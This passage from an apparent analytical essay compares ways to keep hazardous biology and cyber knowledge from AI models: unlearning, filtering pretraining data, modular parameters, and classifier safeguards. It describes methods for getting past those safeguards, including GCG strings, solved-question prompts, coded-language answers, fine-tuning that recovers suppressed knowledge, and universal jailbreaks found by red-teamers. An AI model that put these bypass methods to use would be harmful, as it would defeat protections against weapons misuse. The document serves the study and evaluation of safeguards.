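However, the original models answered nearly all the boundary questions correctly and only about three quarters of the course biology questions, which is odd because doctoral-level questions should be harder. GPT-5.2 may have made the right options easy to spot, for instance by wording them more carefully. If so, part of the fall in scores may reflect a lost ability to use such clues, and we can't tell from the scores what share of expert knowledge the models lost.

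Older results on human-written exam questions support the main finding. Li and colleagues tested CUT, a variant of their method that pushes activations towards those of a novice. Zephyr-7B's score on the general exam's virology questions fell from 52% to 23%, while its college biology score fell by less than a point. On the larger Yi-34B, the virology score fell from 57% to 28% and the computer security score from 84% to 46%. Outside the sciences, using CUT to suppress law also lowered Zephyr-7B's score on jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, from 71% to 32%.

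Better tuning might reduce the loss of boundary knowledge. For the models they trained themselves, Diamant and colleagues chose settings that lowered the hazardous score while preserving the general exam score, but they did not select for boundary knowledge. A provider could also test each setting on boundary questions, though it would need far more than 100 of them. On 100 questions, a model with a true score near 50% can score about ten points higher or lower by chance.

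Users may also lose more than the table suggests, because they seldom ask isolated questions. A virologist may paste in earlier results or a few worked examples. When Diamant and colleagues began prompts with solved boundary questions, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B fell from 47% to exactly 25% on boundary biology, perhaps because it gave the same letter every time. The ELM version rose from 28% to 93%. Solved biology questions had also helped users recover hazardous knowledge from the ELM version, so this kind of prompt helped misusers as well as virologists.

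### Methods that try to spare nearby knowledge

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the retained examples closest to the forget set degraded most, and proposed using them more often in retention training. This may protect the knowledge they cover, but Li and colleagues avoided retain text similar to the forget set because it undermined the suppression. The method would have to preserve vaccine research without reteaching the model hazardous virology.

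Ronchetti's method, published in October 2026, restricts the weight changes instead. It runs harmless expert requests through the model and finds the main directions in which their activations lie. With those directions as the columns of a matrix *V*, the method replaces a proposed weight change Δ*W* with

Δ*W*·(*I* − *VV*ᵀ),

where *I* is the identity matrix. The bracket turns any activation lying entirely along the protected directions into zero, so the change has no effect on it. In the layers Ronchetti edited, 8% of the dimensions were enough on average to cover 95% of the harmless activity, which left plenty of room for unlearning.

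Ronchetti tested this on pairs of similar hazardous and harmless requests from *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark covering 68 dual-use concepts. Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with the hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and it complied with every harmless one, as the original model had. The test didn't check whether the answers were right, so legitimate users could still be getting worse ones.

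The hazardous knowledge also remained largely accessible. Qwen's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. On Granite-4.2-3B, the same version of the method cut that score from 38% to 28%, but it also cut the general exam score from 52% to 32%. Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mostly makes models refuse hazardous requests. It is therefore closer to refusal training than to selective suppression of knowledge.

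None of these tests used a frontier-size model. Ronchetti's models have three or four billion parameters, and those in the boundary test have seven or eight billion. Li and colleagues' results don't suggest that larger models separate neighbouring subjects better. CUT removed 34% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance score in computer security and 64% of Yi-34B's. However, the two models differ in more than size, so this comparison can't settle whether larger models do better.

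### Incoherent text and lost refusals

Multiple-choice exams can also miss damage to how a model writes. In Li and colleagues' comparison, unlearning with LLMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the general exam from 58.5% to 45%, but its rating in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 7.3 to 1.0 on a ten-point scale. CUT lowered the conversation rating by only 0.1 on Zephyr-7B and 0.5 on Yi-34B.

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. NPO and RMU did about equally well on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but NPO did much worse when the model had to follow written instructions or write out solutions to mathematics problems. TAR, a tamper-resistant method built on RMU, also lost much of this ability. DPO, here trained to prefer refusals on the forget set, stayed close to the original model. On hazardous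 questions, both NPO and RMU could produce nonsense, which the multiple-choice score recorded only as a wrong answer.

If the model outputs nonsense, users can at least tell that something is wrong. A fluent wrong answer can waste weeks of a researcher's time, just as it could waste the time of someone trying to misuse the model. A classifier's false alarm frustrates users differently, because it withholds an answer without giving a false one.

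Unlearning can also weaken a model's other safeguards. The small August experiment that fine-tuned suppressed models on school mathematics also measured how often they refused a standard set of harmful requests. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 98% of them, and the version unlearned with IDK-AP refused none. IDK-AP also trains a model to answer normally on the retain set. This may have taught it to answer everything else, including harmful requests, though the experiment didn't test this.

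A provider that released such a model would have made biology answers harder to get while removing the model's protection against other harmful requests. The harm prevented in biology would have to outweigh the new harm elsewhere, even before counting legitimate users' losses. The RMU version also refused less than the original, but RMU with ILU still refused 98%, so suppression doesn't always reduce refusals. A provider can detect the problem by repeating its ordinary refusal tests after unlearning.

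### Who needs the suppressed knowledge

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. About half the questions in a longer version of Li and colleagues' cybersecurity test involve reading low-level code, reviewing program functions or interpreting network traffic. Attackers can use these skills to find weaknesses, and defenders use them to fix those weaknesses or analyse malware. To build the forget set, Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for terms that included "fuzzing", feeding a program unusual inputs until it fails. Software companies do this to find faults before attackers do.

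Biology has similar overlaps. More than a fifth of the questions in the longer biology test concern viral vectors, modified viruses that gene therapy uses to carry DNA into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits but argue that the general public would gain little from wide access to this information. That may be true of most people, but gene-therapy researchers use the same public models.

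Li and colleagues nevertheless think biology is a better candidate for suppression than cybersecurity, because some biological knowledge is mainly useful for attack. Their example is the history of bioweapons programmes, which a model could lose without becoming much worse at vaccine research. The distinction is sensible, but their method was too imprecise to maintain it, and reduced the model's performance on virology in general to the level of guessing. A provider could start with a much narrower forget set and test whether the model still performs well on virology. This would help less in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same knowledge.

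Legitimate users also have less reason than misusers to work around the suppression. A security analyst who gets poor answers from a model will probably switch to another tool, while a criminal may search for a bypass. The suppression can then deprive the analyst of the model's help with the subject but only delay the criminal.

### An unsuppressed model for verified users

Li and colleagues propose giving ordinary users the suppressed model and letting approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, use the original through the API without receiving its weights. The provider would have to check approved users' identities and intentions, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI as a precedent because it had given testers access to less restricted versions of GPT-4.

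This changes both sides of the condition for worthwhile suppression. Suppose the provider approves enough people to restore a share *s* of the loss *L*, and that vetting and running a second model cost *V*. Suppression is then worthwhile if

(*p*₀ − *p*₂)·*H* > (1 − *s*)·*L* + *V*,

where *p*₂ is the probability of serious misuse when some people can use the original. It is higher than with suppression for everyone, because a misuser may get approved or steal an approved account. Strict vetting keeps *p*₂ low but also lowers *s*, since it tends to exclude students, small laboratories and independent security researchers who can't easily prove what they do.

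Storing the second model need not be expensive. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, so a provider could keep two copies of those layers and one of everything else. Running both versions costs more, because the provider has to test each one after every update and direct every request to the right one. A single mistake in the access system could expose the original to everyone. The original also needs its own safeguards and monitoring, because approved users might still misuse it.

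In biology, credentials are an especially weak test of an applicant's intentions. The scientists in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report might well have qualified for access to the unsuppressed model, and a provider checking their applications would have struggled to tell whether any of them meant harm.

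## Compared with filtering the pretraining data

The fifth premise is that suppression adds something to the provider's other safeguards, such as filtering the pretraining data. A model can't reveal a fact it never learned, so a thorough filter brings *R*, the effort of restoring the knowledge with the weights, close to the effort of teaching it for the first time. But a closed provider mainly needs a large *A*, the effort of extracting the knowledge through the API, and most filtering experiments measure *R*.

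### How a filter chooses documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on the same data without documents closely related to biological weapons.

To build the filter, the team started with papers that the developers of WMDP had marked as proxies for hazardous knowledge. Another language model listed the technical terms in these papers, and the team kept 6,178 that were fairly specific to the papers. A program then searched some 400 million documents for these terms. About 92% contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.

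The strict filter discarded every flagged document. The milder filter did the same in the main phase of training. In a shorter final phase, which used more scientific and instructional text, it passed flagged documents to ModernBERT, a small classifier, and kept those labeled harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training, even when the classifier checked flagged documents in both phases.

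The list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A random sample of the terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories routinely use to copy DNA. The strict filter must therefore have discarded a lot of ordinary biomedical text.

It is unclear how much boundary knowledge the models lost as a result. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP. As with suppressed models, a vaccine researcher might notice a loss that these tests would miss.

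### What a model that never learned the material scores

O'Brien and colleagues also examined the WMDP biology test. A model with no knowledge of biology can get 46% right by always choosing the longest answer. Three other language models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question, so the team removed those questions to make a stricter test. In a third version, the model isn't shown the options, and the researchers check which of the four answers it assigns the highest probability.

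The table gives the scores in per cent. Guessing would score 25% on all four tests.

| Training data | All WMDP biology questions | Stricter test | Options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strict filter | 39.9 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Milder filter | 41.2 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

With the options hidden, both filtered models score about as well as guessing. On the stricter multiple-choice test, their lead over guessing is roughly half the unfiltered model's. They may have learned some of the knowledge from documents the filter missed, or the remaining questions may still contain clues.

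A model with almost no hazardous knowledge can get 40% on the full test, so a suppressed model that gets 25 to 30% is doing worse than ignorance alone would explain. Suppression has probably also disrupted its ability to use clues in the answers. An attack that raises its score to 40% may restore only that ability. This suggests that some of the smaller recoveries involved less knowledge than they seemed to, though it can't explain a return to the original model's score, as happens after fine-tuning.

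### Filtering and circuit breaking under prompt attacks

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that trains small add-on sets of weights at several layers. Like RMU, it disrupts the activations for hazardous text and tries to preserve the rest, but it does this by turning the hazardous activations until they are at right angles to their original values. If *h*₀ is the original activation and *h* the new one, training aims for

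*h*·*h*₀ = 0 on hazardous text, and *h* = *h*₀ on harmless text.

The later layers then can't read the information from where they used to. In a second version, training also disturbs the model's activations to bring out the hazardous knowledge, and teaches the model to withstand this. Fine-tuning quickly undoes both versions, so circuit breaking counts as suppression.

Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse when the answer options were hidden. The team then tried two prompt attacks. One put 16 solved questions before the target question, which any API customer could do. The other used GCG, which requires the model's gradients, to find a string that worked across many questions. The paper shows the scores under attack only in charts, but it states the ranking. Circuit breaking resisted the solved questions better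 than filtering did, while filtering resisted GCG better on average.

Suppression therefore did better than filtering against the one attack of the two that an API customer could carry out directly. Using both safeguards made the models more resistant to solved questions than filtering alone did, and results on the other tests were similar. These results are some of the most direct evidence for the fifth premise, although they come from two attacks on fairly weak models that had no chat training.

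### Why filtering's lead shrinks behind an API

Filtering has its largest measured advantage when the attacker can fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on hazardous-proxy papers for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The circuit-broken models soon matched the unfiltered model. The filtered models also improved, but EleutherAI's project summary, *Deep Ignorance*, reports that they were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end.

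The difference was even clearer with harmless fine-tuning. Training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, because those models had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

These are large advantages for a model that anyone can download. But a closed provider can refuse to offer fine-tuning, or repeat the testing and suppression on each customer's fine-tuned copy. Customers can then attack the model only through prompts, and the measured difference between filtering and circuit breaking against prompts is small and depends on the attack. A provider that lets customers fine-tune its best model without these controls benefits much more from filtering.

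Even so, filtering has an advantage against prompts that nobody has tried yet. If the weights still hold the knowledge, some undiscovered prompt might bring most of it back, and whoever finds the prompt can publish it. With filtering, the user has to supply any fact that the model never learned and can't work out, and a published document on one pathogen doesn't help with another in the way that a general bypass would.

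Filtering also protects better if a model is stolen, though the protection is cheap to overcome. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs at about $50 and conclude that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. That seems too low for a full reversal, since the filtered models hadn't caught up with unfiltered ones by the end of the run. Still, ten such runs would cost a thief only $500.

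The training material is a bigger obstacle. According to O'Brien and colleagues, WMDP's data sets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are only a fairly harmless proxy. The researchers suggest that good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work. A thief who stole a suppressed model could do without such material, because a few harmless examples can be enough to bring the knowledge back. A state that had stolen a frontier model could probably assemble the material, but someone who downloaded the stolen weights might not be able to.

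A provider that filters also has no version with the hazardous knowledge to protect, unless it trains a second model on unfiltered data. Without one, it has no such version to offer approved virologists.

Finally, filtering, unlike suppression, can support an inability argument. If long fine-tuning on relevant papers restores little, the model probably never had the knowledge. The provider can also run its hazard tests on the model it serves, without keeping or reconstructing an unsuppressed copy. But the inability argument has to cover everything the model can do with information from other sources, including the user's prompt.

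### When the prompt contains the answer

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous-proxy papers. They gave the models each question first alone and then with the abstract that contained the answer.

According to EleutherAI, the filtered model scored close to guessing without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. The filtered model lacked the facts but could still read and use them when they were supplied. The circuit-broken models mostly failed even when given the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from.

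A model with web search can look up what filtering removed from its pretraining data and put it into its own prompt. Filtering then withholds only information that is hard to find online or that the provider blocks in the search tool. Suppression can still work after the model has found the information.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that in such cases the model may offer little extra help, because the user could run the same search. That argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a novice who has found twenty papers and can't tell which details matter. Their experiment can't show how much the model would help that novice, because its questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert to answer with the abstract to hand. A more useful test would give novices full papers and measure how much a filtered model helps them understand and combine the material.

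The ability to use supplied text can also be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed provider could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only. A trusted virologist would get much of the missing knowledge back, and the provider wouldn't need to train or store a second model. Other users couldn't search the database, though anyone who obtained a document from it could paste it into a prompt.

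Circuit breaking would stop some of that misuse, but it would also hinder a virologist who pasted in her own results, so the provider would have to serve her a version without it. Circuit breaking consists of small add-on weights, which the provider could in principle leave out for approved users if its access system was reliable.

One attack, fine-tuning the models on hazardous-proxy papers and then supplying the abstracts, defeated every defence in the study, including filtering and circuit breaking together. That is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, but customers of a closed model can't fine-tune it unless the provider lets them. Combining the two safeguards is therefore more promising behind an API, where the filter limits what the model knows and circuit breaking limits what it can do with text it is given. An API attacker might still get past both by supplying the abstract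 along with solved questions or irrelevant filler, combinations the study doesn't cover.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Hazardous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Discarding the whole document loses useful text, while keeping it lets the model learn the passage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) avoids this choice by filtering individual tokens. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to keep the models good at biology.

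The experiments tested two ways of filtering medical tokens. With loss masking, the model still reads the tokens, but its predictions of them don't count toward the training loss. Removal also replaces the tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them. A small classifier labels each token as medical or not based on the words on both sides of it, since a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

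Filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did for the same loss of medical ability. It also removed more medical ability overall. With token filtering, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

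Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning on medical text the models needed to match the unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model suppressed with RMU needed the least. Document filtering required 1.5 times as much, loss masking three times as much, and token removal 13 times as much. The advantage of document filtering is surprisingly small compared with O'Brien and colleagues' results, but this measure covers only full recovery. The RMU model improved sharply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, so an attacker content with partial recovery would find it much easier to restore than the filtered models.

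Token filtering might therefore harm legitimate users less and strengthen the provider's inability argument. It is less clear how well it would withstand prompt-based attacks, because Rathi and Radford's attacks used fine-tuning. When asked ordinary health questions in free text, the filtered models sometimes produced repetitive nonsense and sometimes gave fluent but false answers. One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

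A provider would not want a public model to answer like that, so it would still have to train the model to decline. Rathi and Radford found this easier after token removal. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused twice as many new health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so a provider that filters whole documents could end up frustrating users whose requests have nothing to do with medicine.

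### Parameters that a provider can delete

Filtering produces one model for everyone, so a provider that wants one version for the public and another for approved virologists would have to train twice. Some researchers avoid this by training one model on all the data but confining the hazardous knowledge to parameters they can later switch off.

The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a way to control which parts of a network each piece of training data can change. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a simple version in which hazardous examples update only a reserved set of parameters. The developer sets those parameters to zero while the model trains on harmless examples, so the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

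Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each subject its own module. In each layer, a large core network *E*₁ works alongside smaller modules *E*₂, *E*₃ and so on. The layer's output for an input *h* is

*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂·*E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃·*E*₃(*h*) + …,

where each *m* is 1 if the provider has switched the module on and 0 if not. Text about virology always updates the virology module and only sometimes the core. The team tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language, in models with up to five billion parameters. One training run gave results close to those of five separate runs on filtered data. Fine-tuning on a small amount of the missing material restored the ability far less than it did after post-hoc unlearning.

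The modules also worked better than filtering when labels were imperfect. When half the data had no labels, filtering let the unlabelled hazardous text through, and the filtered models did as well on the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model after 85% of its training. Models with the modules switched off did as well as an unfiltered model after 60%. This is probably because once labelled examples have made a module specialise in virology, similar unlabelled text mostly changes that module too. A lot of ability still remained, but Roland and colleagues attribute much of what small models retain to general language skill, and the separation improved with model size.

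Such a model would make it much simpler for a closed provider to give approved users access. The provider could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. If the method worked at full scale, it would weaken the case for suppression, because the public version would resemble a filtered model and approved users wouldn't need a separate one. But a thief who took both the core and the modules would have all of the model's knowledge, so the provider would have to store them separately. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

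*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge after a model has learned it. The method is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Training on hazardous text updates only a chosen group of experts, and the router can't send general text to that group. The other experts are meant to gradually lose their hazardous knowledge, so that deleting the chosen group removes it from the model.

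If this method works, it would get around the inherency position, because the provider would delete parameters from a finished model instead of only retraining it. However, the method leaves the shared parts of the model unchanged, so any hazardous knowledge stored there remains. The other experts may also suppress what they know without losing it. Researchers could test for this by deleting the chosen experts and then fine-tuning the rest on harmless data. If the knowledge returned, the method would have only suppressed it.

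### Facts and skills

Filtering works best when the ability depends on specific facts that appear in few documents. For example, a model can't name the mutations found in an experiment unless it has learned them or can look them up. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such facts with tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. Earlier studies found that filtering toxic text could make models more vulnerable to some attacks. When O'Brien and colleagues tested a model trained on data filtered to remove harmful text, they found little extra resistance to fine-tuning and more vulnerability to worked examples.

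Skills are also hard to filter out, because a model may develop them from harmless material. Maiwald and colleagues measured this in models trained on protein sequences instead of text, leaving viral proteins out of the data for some of them. One test was to predict how mutations affect a protein. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 for viral proteins. In the models trained without viral proteins, it still rose by 0.071, or 36% as much.

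The effect also varied between viruses. In the largest model, filtering caused a large loss for retroviruses but almost none for the family that includes influenza, where the correlation fell by 0.018. A filter can therefore leave out all the data on a virus and barely change a model's ability to make predictions about it. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins restored its ability to predict viral sequences for at most about $80. This matters mainly because developers usually publish the weights of such models.

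Anthropic tried to "differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7. For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, it left cyber tasks out of training. Neither choice is evidence about unlearning or pretraining filtering, because Anthropic didn't disclose the method it used for Opus 4.7, and leaving out tasks is different from leaving out documents.

Opus 5 nevertheless came close to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with stronger hacking skills, at finding vulnerabilities, though it trailed at exploiting them. A plausible explanation is that finding a vulnerability mostly takes reading code closely and noticing where it could fail, which ordinary programming also requires. Turning the flaw into a working attack may depend more on specialised practice. But the two models differ in other ways, and Anthropic has published no version of Opus 5 trained with the cyber tasks, so the gap in exploitation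 may have nothing to do with omitting those tasks.

If the explanation is right, withholding material about hacking will do little to stop a model that programs well from finding flaws. A filter broad enough to prevent this would have to discard much of the text that teaches programming. Diamant and colleagues' boundary questions showed that suppression has the same problem. A provider has a better chance of suppressing specific facts about a pathogen, but a filter can withhold those facts too, if the provider knows which they are before training.

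## Compared with classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier safeguard is a separate detector that checks a model's inputs and outputs while people use the model. Providers have to filter data before training, but they can add a classifier to a finished model without changing its weights. A classifier can also stop the model from using hazardous text that a user or a search engine supplies, which filtering can't do. Several companies already protect their most capable models with classifiers, so the fifth premise depends largely on what suppression adds to a model that has them.

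### Separate detectors for prompts and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model generates it and can cut it off partway.

Both detectors are language models fine-tuned on artificial examples. The team began with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote questions and answers for each kind, and the team added translations, rewordings and known jailbreaks. The harmless examples train the detectors not to block ordinary chemistry.

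The output detector has to run while the answer is being generated, because users see the text as it appears. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers but also interrupts more harmless ones.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the team trained milder classifiers aimed at chemical weapons, which those 3,000 hours of attacks did not test. In automated tests, a model with the milder classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts,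 compared with 14% without them. The milder classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of requests on Claude.ai.

### A cheap probe and a stronger check

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported ways around this design. Attackers could spread a forbidden request across harmless-looking material, or have the model answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the prompt. A classifier that checked only the prompt or only the answer could miss these attacks.

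Such tricks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, but it scored 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's score above chance and the second removed about half.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate detectors with one that reads the prompt and answer together. This cost half as much again to run, so they later put a linear probe in front of it. The probe reads activations that the protected model computes anyway. If *h* is the list of activations from all the model's layers at one token, the probe computes

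*z* = *w*·*h* + *b*,

where training sets *w* and *b*, and a higher *z* means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful. By the team's estimate for Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. The team averaged *z* over 16 tokens, to stop a single odd token from raising an alarm, and weighted the loss at each position *t* in proportion to

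exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ),

where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score and τ a constant. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so training barely penalises the probe for passing the harmless start of an exchange that later becomes harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight, and training corrects it strongly.

In the finished system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

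The table compares this system with its predecessors and shows computing use relative to the older design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
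| Separate input and output detectors | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One detector for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small detector, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a detector | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the compute that the older design added, not of the compute needed to run the model. If the older design added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the newest system adds less than 1%.

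The evidence for better security is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. At the older design's rate, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The team also changed the questions and rewards between campaigns. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak that got at least half the detail on all eight questions. But skilled attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system with a small and a larger detector, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

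The newest system refused one request in 2,000 during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, but the rate could have been much higher for a few users. If one request in 200 concerned biology close to the hazard and all the refusals were among those requests, the system would have refused 10% of them. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

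### How long experts need to get past safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the biological safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert defeated one model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the other model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

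It has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. These jailbreaks got answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so experts can avoid the large losses in accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

Protection also varies widely between companies and subjects. The UK AI Security Institute often found it much easier to get past safeguards outside biology. The Decoder reported that in cybersecurity, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers build similar tools, jailbreaking will take less effort than the time experts need by hand suggests.

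We can't directly compare these figures with the evidence on suppression. Researchers spent many hours attacking the classifiers on commercial models and judged the models' written answers, whereas most of the evidence on suppression consists of exam scores from small open models. The classifiers' performance against determined users is therefore much better documented, although many of the attacks succeeded.

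Suppression has one advantage over classifiers. Someone who partly undoes it may get fluent but wrong answers, as Łucki and colleagues did with RMU, whereas someone who gets past a classifier without degrading the model's answers can use the full model.

### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A conversation can continue after a classifier flags a request. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and tells the user that it has done so (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

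According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5 also falls back to Opus 4.8, but only for cybersecurity. It answers biology questions itself, under safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8. The later Opus 5.5 has stricter biology classifiers, which send dual-use requests to Opus 5. API customers have to set up the switching themselves, and if they don't, the request stops.

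For hacking, the weaker model is much less useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports a test of how often models could exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser with safeguards turned off. Opus 5 wrote a full working exploit in 52% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 9%. Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, did so in 88%. Rerouting therefore has an advantage over suppression, because a prompt can't bring out a skill that Opus 4.8 never had. But the attacker gets the weaker model only if the classifier flags the request.

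Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to catch many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's figure that the switch occurs in under 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of requests in the earlier trial, since a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects. Security researchers quickly noticed the false alarms. SC Media quoted IBM's head of offensive security research as saying that the model rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post.

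Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 5 now let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which software developers do routinely. They still block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code and have to work from the compiled version. In Anthropic's own tests, the Opus 5 classifiers blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's did, while catching nearly the same share of harmful requests.

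Suppression could hardly make this distinction, since both searches use much of the same knowledge. Anthropic points out that in penetration testing and similar work, legitimate and harmful use differ in who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. A classifier can take some of this context into account, but suppression affects all users alike.

Fable 5's users also learn when a weaker model has answered them, whereas users of a model with suppressed knowledge get no such notice. However, a classifier's false alarm can interrupt work that suppression would not affect, such as summarising an article that mentions a pathogen.

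### Changing the safeguard and watching for attacks

Suppression adds nothing to the computing cost of each answer. That would have been a large advantage over the classifiers of 2025, but it is a small one if a probe handles most of the traffic. The provider also has to pay for unlearning and retesting whenever it updates the model, which could easily cost more than running the probe.

Classifiers are easier to update. In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. The repair took at most 18 days and didn't require changes to the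 main model.

That repair dealt with one reported technique, which according to Anthropic exposed only routine defensive work. A broader weakness could take longer to fix. But a provider that needs to respond immediately can lower a classifier's threshold without training, accepting more false alarms in the meantime. To cover a new subject, the provider can add rules to the constitution and generate new training examples. With suppression, either change would require another round of unlearning and testing.

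Exemptions are also simpler with classifiers. The provider still has to vet applicants, but it can exempt an account without maintaining a second set of weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic gives only selected partners the version with fewer restrictions. It also runs a programme that removes some cybersecurity blocks for verified defenders, and another for organisations doing legitimate life-sciences research. The cybersecurity programme doesn't include Opus 5.5.

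A classifier also alerts the provider to possible misuse. The provider can then log the flagged request, look for a pattern in the account's requests and ban the user. Anthropic considers signs of an account's trustworthiness when it adjusts its safeguards, and it charges for some blocked requests to make coordinated attacks harder. When suppression works, the user gets a poor answer, but the provider has no record of the attempt unless it monitors the traffic in some other way.

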